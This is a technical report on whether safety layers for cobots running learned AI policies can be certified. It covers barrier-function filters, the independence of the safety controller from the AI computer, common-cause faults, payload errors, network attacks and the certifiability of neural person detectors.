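AEGIS collided in almost a third of runs, even though the barrier condition comes with a proof and several of these papers refer to guarantees. Its theorem assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that its model's ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. *VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, and some to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee likewise depends on perception never underestimating an obstacle.

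Such errors are easy to produce. When Son and colleagues gave the same avoidance controller a depth camera instead of proximity sensors, the arm hit a sheet of glass that did not appear in the depth image and an object that approached behind the arm, out of the camera's view. InteR-VLA's filter also relies on a depth camera, along with a neural network that finds the obstacle in the image.

Nobody has shown that a vision-language model or a single ordinary depth camera misses people as rarely as performance level d requires, so neither is safety-rated. A filter that depends on either may greatly improve the robot's behaviour, but it does not count towards certification, so the integrator has to set the certified limits on speed, force and distance as if the filter were absent. The filter can then use a wider margin and act earlier, so that the certified layer seldom has to stop the arm.

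PACS is closer to something an assessor could accept, because its check is conventional software with stated assumptions. It would still need a safety-rated computer and a safety-rated source for the person's position with a known maximum error. Timing also needs attention. Parma and colleagues tested a barrier-function controller on separation rules, and its solver missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time, the controller repeated its previous command. One repeated command is probably harmless, but a safety function needs a justified response for every such case.

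### Lost production and the temptation to loosen the limits

The study by Parma and colleagues also shows how much cautious protection can hinder a robot's work. They simulated a UR10e arm repeating a pick-and-place path for 15,000 seconds next to recorded human movements. One controller applied the standard separation rule and could only slow down or stop. The other two used a barrier function based on the predicted minimum distance to the person. One of these could leave the path freely, while the other could also slow down but could stray only a limited distance from the path.

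| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Mean path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 41 | 100% | None by design |
| Barrier function, limited detours | 789 | 92.9% | 1.4 cm |
| Barrier function, free detours | 994 | 62.9% | 3.8 cm |

Under the standard rule, a lap took about six minutes instead of 15 to 19 seconds. This may overstate the loss, because at its average of 15% of planned speed, the arm should have completed nearly 150 laps. The gain also comes from two changes, since the barrier function permits detours and drops the worst-case assumption about the person. The fastest controller missed more than a third of its waypoints, which would make it useless for most assembly work. On the real arm, the mean errors were 1.1 and 2.3 centimetres.

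The robot followed a taught path, so the experiment does not show what a learned policy would do after such detours. A controller 4 centimetres off a taught path can return to it, but the policies in Son and colleagues' trials mostly did not recover without help.

A factory that loses this much production has a strong incentive to loosen the protection, and some ways of doing so are easy and look harmless. Under the separation rule with the UR10e's settings, cutting the margin for measurement errors and late detection from 25 to 10 centimetres lets the arm move a quarter faster when a person is a metre away. Staff would see the extra output the same day but notice the danger only when the sensor detects a hand late. They could also enter a lower walking speed, move the scanner's boundary or switch the protection off for a busy shift. Bypassing a layer that stops the robot every few minutes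 is surely foreseeable misuse, so an integrator should estimate the stop rate during the risk assessment and lock the safety settings.

Running the arm faster between stops is not a simple remedy either. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) doubled the speed of most of a simulated parcel task. The learned policy's success rate fell from 100% to 53%, although its demonstrations had included that speed. The scripted controller it had learned from still succeeded 84% of the time.

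### A trial that could decide between the filters

None of these experiments combined a learned policy, moving workers and a certified safety layer over a long period of production. A useful trial would run one policy at one bench with three filters: braking along the path, a barrier function with ordinary training data, and a barrier function with varied data. Each filter would run above the same certified layer. By the usual statistical criteria, detecting a fall in success from 95% to 93% takes about 2,200 cycles per filter, or about 37 hours at 60 cycles an hour.

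The trial should record how often the certified layer stopped the arm, how much time each stop added to the task, and what the robot did in the minute after every intervention, including dropping parts or hitting the fixture. If people usually move away within a few seconds, braking is likely to be the better choice, because it doesn't require the policy to do anything new. If they often leave an arm or a crate in the way, the robot needs to take detours, and the policy needs training data that cover them.

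## Whether the safety controller is independent of the AI computer

Each filter in such a trial would run above a certified safety layer, and the comparison would mean little if the policy could weaken that layer. On a typical cobot with a learned policy, an AI computer sends motion commands over a cable to the robot's control box, which contains the safety controller. The safety layer protects people only if the AI computer cannot change the safety controller's settings and no single fault can cause errors in both. Integrators can easily violate either condition by accident.

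### Inside the safety layer

A safety controller usually has two processors that do the same calculations in parallel and stop the arm if their results differ. Many cobots also have two position sensors in each joint, so that a fault in one can be detected by comparing their readings. To stop the arm, the controller uses safe torque off, which removes the energy the motors need to produce torque, and brakes that close when they lose power, so a cut wire also stops the arm.

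According to ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), its robots instead compare the motor position that the robot's main computer commanded with the position that the drive system measured. If the two differ by more than a permitted lag, the drive is not carrying out its commands correctly. This comparison can't reveal a dangerous command, because the positions also match when the drive carries one out correctly. A further check compares the arm's position and speed with limits that an authorised user has set, and it catches a dangerous command only if the command breaks one of those limits.

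The measured positions also reach ABB's safety controller through the main computer, though a separate process handles them from the one that handles the commands. This is a good reason to run a learned policy on another computer, but it is not a defect, since the Swedish research institute RISE assessed and certified the design.

There are three standard ways to stop. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* (2026) gives these uses for them:

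| Stop category | What happens | Use on a Universal Robots arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller cuts motor power at once | A fault, or a limit exceeded |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then the controller cuts the power | Emergency stop button |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm and stay powered while the controller monitors the standstill | A scanner or light curtain detects a person |

Cutting the power at once (a category 0 stop) can take longer to halt a joint than a controlled stop (category 1). Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) gives maximum stopping times for the base joint of 655 milliseconds in category 0 and 625 in category 1. For the third joint, category 0 is faster, at 445 milliseconds compared with 794. The base joint can turn another 0.67 radians while stopping, so a gripper 80 centimetres from the axis would travel another 54 centimetres.

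### What the AI computer can change

Universal Robots sells an AI add-on with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin computer and a stereo camera. Customers plug the camera into the computer and connect the computer to the robot's control box with an Ethernet cable, according to the quick-start guide. Intel's *UR5e Vision and Controls Deployment Configuration* has a similar layout, with a private cable between the AI computer and the control box and an add-on that lets the AI computer control the arm. In both cases, the AI computer's commands reach the motors only through the robot's own control software.

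| Item | Can the AI computer change it? |
|---|---|
| Target positions and speeds | Yes, while the robot accepts external control |
| Gripper | Usually, and the robot's safety system does not monitor it |
| Declared payload and tool | Often, through the robot program |
| Choice between normal and reduced safety limits | Only if the integrator connects it to that safety input |
| Speed, force and position limits | Not in normal use, because a person must first unlock them |

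A password locks the safety settings. Universal Robots' *Unlock Safety Settings* prints the default password, so if the integrator never changes it, anyone who reads the manual can unlock the limits. A checksum, a short code calculated from all the safety settings, helps detect changes because it changes when any setting does. Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility* advertises software that lets external equipment monitor this code. Neither the password nor the checksum shows that the limits were right for the job.

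Many experiments with learned policies use Franka arms. Franka Robotics warns in its *FR3 certification remarks* that the arm may deviate from the product manual when a researcher controls it through the company's research interface. An integrator who connects a policy through this interface should check which of the manual's safety statements still apply.

### One unsafe command, from policy to standstill

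Universal Robots (2018) published detailed times for the safety functions of its older CB3 controller. Suppose a policy controls a UR5 arm with a tool speed limit of 0.5 metres per second and, after a confusing image, outputs an action that requires 1.5 metres per second.

1. At 0 milliseconds, the AI computer sends the action. The control box treats it like any other motion command.
2. Within a few milliseconds, the ordinary motion software slows the command to keep the arm below its limit. This is normally the end of the matter. Universal Robots designs its arms so that normal use never reaches a limit, and an integrator validates a limit by trying to exceed it and failing.
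3. Suppose the motion software fails and the arm passes 0.5 metres per second. The safety system needs 16 to 33 milliseconds to detect a fault, and Universal Robots recommends planning for 33.
4. The safety system then cuts the power. The company's worst case for an emergency stop is 1,250 milliseconds, made up of a 524-millisecond timer and a power cut at full speed. The power cut therefore accounts for up to 726 milliseconds, and the arm is still at most 759 milliseconds after it passed the limit.

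A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.21 metres in that time. This figure assumes an arm at full speed, and the usual protective stop is much quicker. If the policy stays within every limit but steers the arm towards a worker who has just crossed a scanner's boundary, the scanner triggers a category 2 stop of about 400 milliseconds. With 33 milliseconds for detection, the worker covers 69 centimetres, plus the distance covered during the scanner's own delay.

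The AI computer plays no part after the first step, so the arm will stop just as quickly if that computer crashes or keeps sending the same action. However, the safety controller does not stop the arm if the action stays within every limit and nobody crosses the boundary, even if the arm is about to set a casting down on somebody's hand. The controller reacts only once the force on the hand exceeds the force limit.

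### Faults that affect both sides

Two channels protect against a fault in one of them. They do much less against a common cause, such as overheating, that disables both. Suppose each channel fails dangerously λ times an hour, an engineer finds such failures only at a check every *T* hours, and a share β of the failures affects both channels. The rate at which the pair fails is then roughly

λ(pair) ≈ λ²*T* + βλ

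If each of two channels fails once in a million hours, checks take place every 1,000 hours, and 2% of failures disable both channels at once (β = 2%), independent failures disable both channels at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and common causes do so at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 20 times as often. ISO 13849 therefore requires designers to score at least 65 out of 100 points for measures that protect against common causes. Separate wiring and different technologies both earn points.

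This analysis normally covers the two safety channels. With a learned policy, it should also cover everything the policy shares with the safety layer, because a single fault there could both create a danger and remove the protection against it.

A shared camera is the clearest case of lost independence. If the policy and the person detector use the same camera and steam covers the lens, the policy may steer the robot into a worker whom the detector also misses. The usual remedy is to use different sensors, for instance a certified laser scanner for protection and a camera for the task. In NVIDIA's warehouse design, a monitor instead checks for blocked cameras and unfamiliar images, and switches the vehicle's own protection back on if it finds either. This helps when steam covers the lens, but may not help when the network misses a person in a clear, familiar image.

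If a power supply shared by the safety controller and the AI computer fails completely, the brakes close and the arm stops. A brief dip in voltage, perhaps when the graphics processor starts a heavy calculation, is more dangerous because it can make a processor calculate wrongly without switching it off. Designers therefore give the safety controller its own supply and a circuit that stops the arm when the voltage leaves the allowed range.

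On a shared network, a stream of camera images can delay a stop signal. Safety protocols, such as PROFIsafe, number and time each message, and the receiver stops the machine if one is late or damaged. The CB3 controller's safety system detects any communication failure inside the arm within 16 milliseconds. Ordinary motion commands have no such protection, so a delayed command can still move the arm. Ando proposes that each action from a VLA carry an expiry time, for example 500 milliseconds. An arm moving at one metre per second travels half a metre in 500 milliseconds, so the expiry time should suit the task.

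Integrators can also break independence on purpose. Universal Robots' arms have a normal and a reduced set of limits, and a safety input selects between them. If an integrator connects the AI computer's person detector to that input so that the arm speeds up when the bench looks empty, the detector becomes part of the safety function. The switch to reduced limits can also take 500 milliseconds on the CB3 controller, and a walking person covers 80 centimetres in that time. Only safety-rated devices should control that input, and a safety-rated controller outside the robot should monitor the checksum.

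### Payload data and the sense of touch

A cobot without a force sensor detects contact by comparing the torque in its joints with the torque it expects from its own weight, motion and load. In simplified form,

τ(contact) = τ(measured) − [*M*(*q*)*q̈* + *c*(*q*, *q̇*) + *g*(*q*)]

where *q* stands for the joint angles, *M* for the distribution of mass, *c* for the effects of speed and *g* for gravity. The terms in brackets depend on the load in the gripper. If a policy picks up a two-kilogram casting but tells the controller that the gripper is empty, the controller sees an unexplained downward pull of about 20 newtons. When the casting then comes down on a hand, the hand's upward push first has to cancel that pull. An arm set to stop at 100 newtons would stop at about 120.

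Franka Robotics warns that wrong values for the payload's mass or centre of mass can cause dangerous, uncontrolled motion, and ABB's supervision functions also depend on correct payload settings. According to the Safety FAQ, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 makes payload mass and centre of gravity safety parameters. To avoid relying on the policy's estimate of the load, an integrator can set limits that are safe for every load the robot might carry, or have a safety-rated function check the load after each grasp.

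Jerky commands disturb the same calculation through the acceleration *q̈*. The target can jump between action chunks, and the estimated acceleration may be briefly wrong. An error of 5 metres per second squared on an effective mass of 10 kilograms looks like a contact force of 50 newtons. This mostly causes false stops, but an engineer may raise the force limit to prevent them, and it then takes a harder real contact to stop the robot. It is better to smooth the commands in conventional software before they reach the motors. A separate force sensor or touch-sensitive skin also helps because it measures contact more directly.

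### Attacks through the network

An attacker who takes over the AI computer can command any motion, but a safety layer designed for the worst possible policy already allows for that. The greater danger is that the attacker uses the AI computer to reach other devices in the control box. Many AI computers connect to the internet for model updates, so only that computer sits between the robot and the internet.

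In March 2026, Universal Robots found a fault of this kind in its own software. According to its *Safety Notice* (2026), some network services kept running although the screen showed them as disabled. Some also accepted remote commands while a person was controlling the arm with the teach pendant, the handheld control panel. The arm could therefore have moved without warning while someone was within reach. The ports were closed by default, so a user had to have opened them first, and the company had no reports of this happening to customers. It fixed the fault in version 5.25.1.

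An AI computer needs an open connection to control the arm, so robots with learned policies are more likely than most to meet that condition. The notice concerned who could command the arm and reported no failure of the speed or force limits. But those limits may assume that nobody has a hand in the gripper, although a person teaching the robot often has one there.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 addresses both problems. It allows only one source of control at a time, enforced by a safety-rated function, and requires a security assessment of the robot. Universal Robots plans to have its arms certified to this edition by January 2027, so its current certificates do not cover the single-source rule. TÜV Rheinland has certified the company's process for developing secure software, and a security certificate for the PolyScope X software is planned by 2027. Until then, integrators can use a private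 cable, keep unused ports closed and put a firewall between the AI computer and any other network.

### A separate controller or a single chip

A separate safety controller has its own board, power supply and software, and is connected to the AI computer by a cable, so an assessor can list everything that passes between them. A mixed-criticality chip runs both the AI and the safety software, which saves space and lets safety functions use the AI's camera data with less delay. But because the two share hardware, the chip's maker has to show freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in the AI software cannot corrupt or delay the safety software.

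NVIDIA's IGX Thor is the best-known attempt to combine a robot's safety controller and AI computer. It is the hardware for NVIDIA's safety platform, Halos for Robotics. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the platform launched on 22 June 2026 with the humanoid maker Agility Robotics as its first user. The Thor chip contains a "safety island", a group of redundant processors with its own memory, power rail and clocks. A hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts, can keep the AI software separate from the safety software. A safety microcontroller sits on the board outside the chip, so it can continue monitoring even if a fault disables the whole chip.

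In its June 2026 product brief, NVIDIA calls its development processes "compliant" with ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, but only "compatible" with IEC 61508. ISO 26262 has its own scale, which runs from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest.

| Part | Level or standard | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Development processes for the chip and Halos Core, the base software | ASIL D, "compatible" up to SIL 3 | NVIDIA's statement |
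| Thor chip, random hardware failures | ASIL B, "compatible" up to SIL 2 | NVIDIA's statement |
| Safety island, random hardware failures | "Compatible" up to SIL 3 | NVIDIA's statement |
| Thor chip | ISO 26262 | TÜV SÜD had inspected it |
| Halos Core | ISO 26262 | TÜV SÜD had certified it |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor link, for robots | Readiness for functional safety certification | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting them |
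| Agility's humanoid, Digit | IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, among others | Inspection by NVIDIA's laboratory, with outside certification to follow |

The statements about the two TÜV companies come from NVIDIA's launch announcement, which appeared in GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* and was reposted by Hernández Dalas (2026) in *NVIDIA releases Halos, a full-stack safety system for robotics*. NVIDIA's developer article makes the stronger claim that assessments by both companies confirm compliance for cars and robots. The announcement is more reliable on this point because an inspection that is still under way cannot have confirmed compliance. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls the hardware "safety certifiable", which is fair because the hardware still needs a certificate for use in robots.

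NVIDIA runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers integrate its products. Customers then take the laboratory's report to an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, for the final certificate. Because NVIDIA has a stake in the laboratory's findings, the outside certificate provides most of the assurance.

For a cobot with an ordinary policy, a separate safety controller seems the better choice today, because the robot already contains a certified one. A chip like Thor is attractive when the safety function needs AI, for example to detect people. Isolating the safety logic then solves only part of the problem, because the logic still depends on what the AI detects, as it does in NVIDIA's forklift design.

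### When stopping is dangerous

Even a fully independent safety controller can do harm if stopping is the wrong response. The most familiar case is a hand trapped under a gripper. ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, so an arm that stops after pressing 2 millimetres into a hand holds it with 150 newtons, above the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand. The brakes hold the arm there after a category 0 stop, and the motors do after a category 2 stop. The robot therefore needs a way to back off or to let a worker push the arm away, and workers need to practise using it.

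The load can also be a problem. Franka Robotics warns that objects may fall from the gripper when the power goes off and injure hands or feet. A gripper that stays closed without power prevents this, but solvent can still spill from a cup that the arm was tipping when it stopped. Heavy loads can also change the kind of stop. On an older generation of ABB robots, a function monitored the braking in a category 1 stop and cut the power if the arm did not slow enough. ABB's *SafeMove functions* (2020) notes that a heavy load can trigger this more often. The function monitored only stops started by the safety controller, so a stop commanded by the AI computer would not have had that protection.

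A humanoid robot that loses power falls over. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the fall releases about 530 joules, more than a thousand times the 0.49 joules allowed for a blunt contact with the hand. Not all of that energy would reach a bystander, but no contact limit for cobots is close to that high. To stop safely, the robot must stand still and keep balancing, so the balance controller becomes part of the safety function. If that controller is a learned policy, the policy and the safety layer are no longer separate. ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, is still in development, with NVIDIA among the contributors.

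### Evidence for a particular product

An assessor would need a drawing that shows every connection between the AI computer and the rest of the robot, including power and cameras, and a list of the values the AI computer can write. Each shared part needs a common-cause analysis, and each writable value needs an explanation of why no setting can weaken a safety function.

An engineer should then try to prove the drawing wrong. With full administrator rights on the AI computer, the engineer could send the most violent commands the interface accepts, flood the network, freeze the camera image, declare false payloads and cut the computer's power mid-movement. The limits and checksum should stay at their documented values throughout, and no stop should take longer than documented. If 3,000 such trials produce no late stop, the rate of late stops under those conditions is probably below one in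 a thousand. These trials are far from enough to demonstrate performance level d, but a single late stop would reveal a connection missing from the drawing.

The stop itself needs a similar test. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's authorization at random points in its task and comparing its behavior with the approved exit plan. If the policy can pick up anything on the bench, those points should include moments when the robot is holding the heaviest part, pouring a liquid or pressing down on an instrumented dummy hand.

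## Whether deep-learning detection of people can be certified

A safety controller that is independent of the policy still depends on a sensor to detect people. For separation monitoring, the sensor must detect any person or limb in the zone within a known time and position error, and it must not fail dangerously more often than the performance level allows. The integrator can compensate for delay and position error fairly easily by increasing the separation distance, but this does not protect a person whom the sensor misses altogether.

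### Detecting an object and recognising a person

A safety laser scanner covers a single plane, while some newer certified sensors cover a volume. SICK's safeVisionary2 is a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance by how long light takes to return. Robotics and Automation News (2023) lists its safety range as 2 metres and its performance level (PL) as c. According to SICK's *Off to the third dimension*, the camera also detects the upper body and arms, which often allows a shorter safety distance.

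Ultrasonic sensors use echoes instead of light. Sonair's *2D sees a slice* describes ADAR, a sensor that covers 180 by 180 degrees and detects glass and hanging obstacles. Vision Systems Design's *3D Ultrasonic Sensing Technology Could Boost Robot Safety Performance* explains that ADAR has no moving parts because software steers the beam. Pepperl+Fuchs offers an ultrasonic system that monitors the space just ahead of a driverless forklift's forks. Radar works in dust, darkness and smoke.

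All these sensors detect that something is there without having to identify it. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for ADAR defines the safety function as detecting "persons, body parts or hazardous objects" above a certain size. An assessor can check such a function by placing a test object of that size at many points in the zone. The drawback is that the arm stops for a parcel cart as well as for a person's leg.

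A neural network can recognize a person and locate the limbs. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, describe a detector developed at Fraunhofer IKS that stops a robot arm for people but lets it keep working when a driverless vehicle passes. Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif, in *KoARob*, used networks to keep an arm further from a worker's head than from the hands. This can save a lot of time because the energy limit for blunt contact is more than four times as high for the hand as for the face, so an arm with the same effective mass may approach a hand about twice as fast. SARA shield also needs the position of each body part, which a scanner cannot supply.

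### How many failure-free hours a test needs

Suppose a detector fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without such a failure is e^(−λ*T*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a failure-free test must last until this probability has fallen to 5%:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3/λ

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Failure-free hours needed | One unit | A thousand units |
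|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years | 42 days |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

If one failure occurs during the PL d test, the required test time rises to about 4.7 million hours. The test must also have as many people as the workplace where the detector will be used, doing the same kinds of things, because hours with nobody present don't show whether the detector misses people. Somebody also has to notice each miss, which is difficult because the detector reports nothing when it misses a person.

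Makers of conventional sensors do not run such tests. ADAR's certified rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and demonstrating that rate by testing would take 20 million failure-free hours. exida instead gives failure rates for the hardware, which add up to 2,951 dangerous failures per billion hours. The sensor's diagnostics detect 2,801 of these, and the remaining 150 per billion hours are the certified rate.

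That rate does not count the times a working sensor fails to detect someone. For a conventional sensor, rules for the design process and tests with standard objects cover such misses reasonably well, because the physics of an echo or a reflection is well understood. For a neural network, such misses are a far larger problem than the failures the rate counts.

### Why more images do not solve the problem

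A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every miss were dangerous and independent of the others, PL d would allow about one miss in 10¹¹ images. But missing a person in a single image barely delays the stop, so a designer might combine several images and accept a much higher miss rate for each.

Kurzidem and colleagues tried this calculation with a target of PL b. On 2,520 deliberately difficult images with 7,532 labelled people, their detector missed 1,897, or about 25%. They calculated that combining nine consecutive images would meet the target only if the misses were independent, in which case the chance of missing a person in all nine would be 0.2518⁹, which is less than 10⁻⁵.

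Even if misses are independent, this seems too generous, because it compares a probability per group of images with a rate per hour. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 12,000 groups of nine. If somebody were always in view, the detector would miss them in all nine images of a group about once every 20 hours. Meeting the target would take groups of about fifteen images, which span half a second, and a person can walk 80 centimetres in that time.

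The bigger problem is that consecutive images are nearly identical, so a network that misses a kneeling worker will probably keep missing them until they stand up. Let *q* be the share of situations in which the network misses the person throughout, and *p* the chance of a miss per image in all other situations. The probability of missing *n* images in a row is then

*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ

Combining more images makes the second term very small but does not change *q*. Suppose people enter the zone 60 times an hour and the network misses one person in a thousand in every image taken of them. It then fails about every 17 hours, however many images the software combines. PL d would require *q* to be below one in 60 million. A test therefore needs many different people and situations, and a million images of the same few workers add little.

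### Occlusion, posture and clothing

Kurzidem and colleagues sort the dangerous misses into three groups. Some people are partly hidden, often by a box they are carrying. Others are crouching, bending or lying down, while most training images show people standing or walking. The rest look unusual because of their clothing, such as a fire protection suit. All of these situations are normal in a factory.

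Earlier systems for robot cells missed people fairly often too. Bermuth and colleagues cite one with a miss rate of at least 4% and another that detected 91.5% of people in the danger zone. In their own trial, ankles were the hardest joints to locate because they were often out of view.

Neither team reports how its detector performs on gloved hands or different skin tones. Both could matter, especially for a network that locates hands, and an average miss rate can hide poor performance on a small group. If one worker in twenty wears thick gloves and the network misses their hands 10% of the time, this adds only half a percentage point to the overall miss rate, but those workers would be unprotected in one of every ten reaches. Test results should list such groups separately.

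Appearance can also affect conventional cameras. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a specification for stereo cameras, includes an analysis of how a sphere looks against a background of the same colour. Engineers can calculate how little contrast a sphere will have, but not how a network will respond to a person in an unfamiliar suit.

### Vision-language models as collision monitors

A vision-language model is trained on a far wider range of images than a small detector, so it might recognise people in unusual clothes or postures more often. However, a safety monitor also has to detect whether the robot is about to hit them. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested this in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, using a simulated mobile robot in homes. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 short clips of three moments each.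 In one task, the models had to classify the robot as safe, touching its surroundings or touching a person. In the other, they had to predict whether a collision was about to happen.

The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance over the three possible answers and penalises both misses and false alarms. Each is the model's best result across all image types and camera views in the main tests.

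| | Present collision | Imminent collision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 51% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 50% | 44% |
| Human expert, all camera views | 74% | 75% |

On average, the models identified an imminent collision with a person 57% of the time, and they also raised many false alarms. With all camera views, GPT-5.5 gave a warning in 74% of near misses, compared with 22% for the expert. Gemini Robotics-ER gave fewer false alarms but was no better at telling the three situations apart.

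Wang and colleagues then used real recordings of people walking near a robot. When judging whether the robot was dangerously close, GPT-5.5 was right in 52% of clips, about the same as guessing. Its distance estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured distances, so unrealistic simulation was not the only problem.

The expert's imperfect score shows that some clips did not contain enough information, and a safety system would receive more than three moments. Newer models may also do much better. But models that now miss a large share of collisions would have to miss almost none before they could count as a safety function. For now, a vision-language model is better suited to giving extra warnings on top of a certified layer.

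### Ways to protect against the network's mistakes

Kurzidem and colleagues back up their network with conventional motion detection, which looks for changes between images. It can detect a moving worker in a fire suit whom the network does not recognise. It is less useful when someone stays still, as people often do in postures the network has trouble recognising, such as kneeling over a repair.

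A certified distance sensor also detects people who are not moving. Sonair, quoted in All About Industries, argues that ADAR can check the space around a robot independently of cameras and AI. But if this sensor stops the arm for every object, the network can't make the robot more productive, because the gain comes from letting the arm continue when the object is a cart or a hand. Once the network can cancel or prevent a stop, its mistakes can injure someone.

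Another approach is to combine different networks. Bermuth and colleagues used three, with five stereo cameras, at a table where people checked returned parcels that a KUKA arm had brought them. They labelled 1,100 images of ten people. Each network by itself failed to place between 0.6% and 2.1% of the joints within half a metre of their true position. The team tried two ways of combining the results:

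| Method | Distance within which it found every joint | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop unless all three networks agree | 45 cm | The robot stops in 21% of images |
| Treat every joint that any network reports as real | 30 cm | 12% of reported joints are more than 50 cm from a real one |

The first method's stops are unevenly distributed, because the robot may remain still for as long as a worker stands where the cameras have a poor view. The second method makes the robot avoid some empty space but seems more practical. Speed is a problem for both, since the slowest network processed 6.2 sets of images a second on a powerful graphics card, and a person walks 26 centimetres in the time it needs for one set.

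Bermuth and colleagues describe the combined result as 100% reliability over a short period. Even if all 1,100 images had been independent, finding no misses would show only that the true miss rate was probably below 0.27%. The images were not independent, because they came in bursts of ten a second and showed only ten people. One of the networks also suggested each label's initial position before a person corrected it, so some shared mistakes may have gone unnoticed. The team accepts that certification would need much longer testing. It also places the system in category B, the most basic architecture in ISO 13849, because the three networks feed into a single channel.

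Uncertainty thresholds require fewer resources. A network usually gives each possible person a score, and the system can stop the arm even when the score is low. This catches more people but also causes more false stops. It does not help when the network confidently misses a worker, giving them almost the same score as an empty floor. Some systems therefore add a second method to detect objects unlike the training data. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* lists one such method among the institute's work.

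The safest rule is probably to treat anything unknown as a person. Veo FreeMove, a certified commercial system that Bermuth and colleagues describe, uses depth cameras to separate the background and the robot from everything else. Each camera has two sensors that check each other. Any large unexplained object stops the arm, so the system does not need to recognise a person in a fire suit. However, it cannot distinguish a hand from a head.

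A network could refine this rule by exempting only objects it recognises, such as a particular model of driverless vehicle. It would then fail dangerously if it mistook a person for that vehicle, which should happen less often than overlooking a person. A worker walking behind the vehicle or leaning over it would still be a difficult case. Exempting recognised objects looks like the most promising use of a network for separation monitoring, since most unfamiliar situations would cause an unnecessary stop instead of an injury.

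### Standards for sensors that protect people

The stereo camera specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3, covers fixed cameras that detect objects between 14 and 200 millimetres in size. It excludes "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected", so it is of little use to the maker of a neural person detector. It also excludes moving cameras, such as one on the robot's wrist. The working group recommended independent review even for these simpler devices, and considered them unsuitable for safety unless someone could establish a high level of confidence in them.

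For anything it leaves out, IEC refers to IEC TS 62998-1, which applies to safety sensors more generally. Its scope, as quoted by GlobalSpec, includes distinguishing people from other objects, and its performance classes correspond to the existing safety levels. According to the IEC (2019), it places particular emphasis on how dependably a sensor detects people under different environmental conditions. It does not cover "proven in use", the argument that years of successful operation show a component to be safe. Part 3 (IEC, 2023) gives guidance on the physical properties of people that matter to each kind of sensor. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety of machinery* (2023), it also covers the use of algorithms to improve detection or to derive decisions from measurements.

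The IEC is turning Part 1 into a full international standard. iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026) reproduces the opening pages of a draft on which voting closed on 1 May 2026, and lists publication for September 2027. The draft has a table of minimum probabilities for correct decisions and another that limits how often environmental influences may make the sensor lose its ability to detect. These limits apply to a sensor that is working normally, so they cover errors that a hardware failure rate doesn't count. The draft also lets a sensor report its confidence along with a decision, which could give uncertainty thresholds a recognised role.

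A developer would still have to show that a probability measured on test images holds in a real factory. Kurzidem and colleagues found no machinery standard that explains how to develop a neural network for detecting people, so they borrowed a procedure from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Developers define the safety requirements and operating conditions, collect data, choose a model, test it and correct its weaknesses, repeating these steps until the evidence supports a safety case. The procedure is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it does not determine how many missed detections are acceptable.

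### Products with a certificate by late 2026

At least one company says it has already certified an AI person detector. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces SIL 1 certification for NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that stops a machine when it detects a person. The announcement does not name the certifying body or explain which functions the network performs and which, if any, conventional checks perform. SIL 1 permits ten times the rate of dangerous failures that PL d does.

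Sonair's ADAR One received its certificate in June 2026 and is suitable for SIL 2 and PL d applications, according to The Robot Report. SGS Fimko certified Mantis Robotics' MR-1 arm a few months earlier. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (2026) reports that all the arm's safety features meet PL d and that it detects moving objects by measuring their range. The company advertises "physical AI", but its description does not establish that a neural network performs the certified detection.

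AI CERTs describes a joint system from Algorized and KUKA in which an AI model uses data from a SIL 2 radar module to distinguish people from robots and fixed objects. The module's certificate does not cover the model.

| Product | Certified level | Neural network inside the certified function? |
|---|---|---|
| Invanta NeuraSafe, camera | SIL 1 | Apparently yes |
| Sonair ADAR One, ultrasonic sensor | SIL 2, PL d | Probably not |
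| SICK safeVisionary2, time-of-flight camera | PL c | Probably not, since it reacts to any object in a set field |
| Veo FreeMove, depth cameras | Certified | Apparently not |
| Mantis MR-1, arm with range sensing | PL d | Not disclosed |
| Radar module used by Algorized and KUKA | SIL 2 for the module | No, the AI model is a separate addition |

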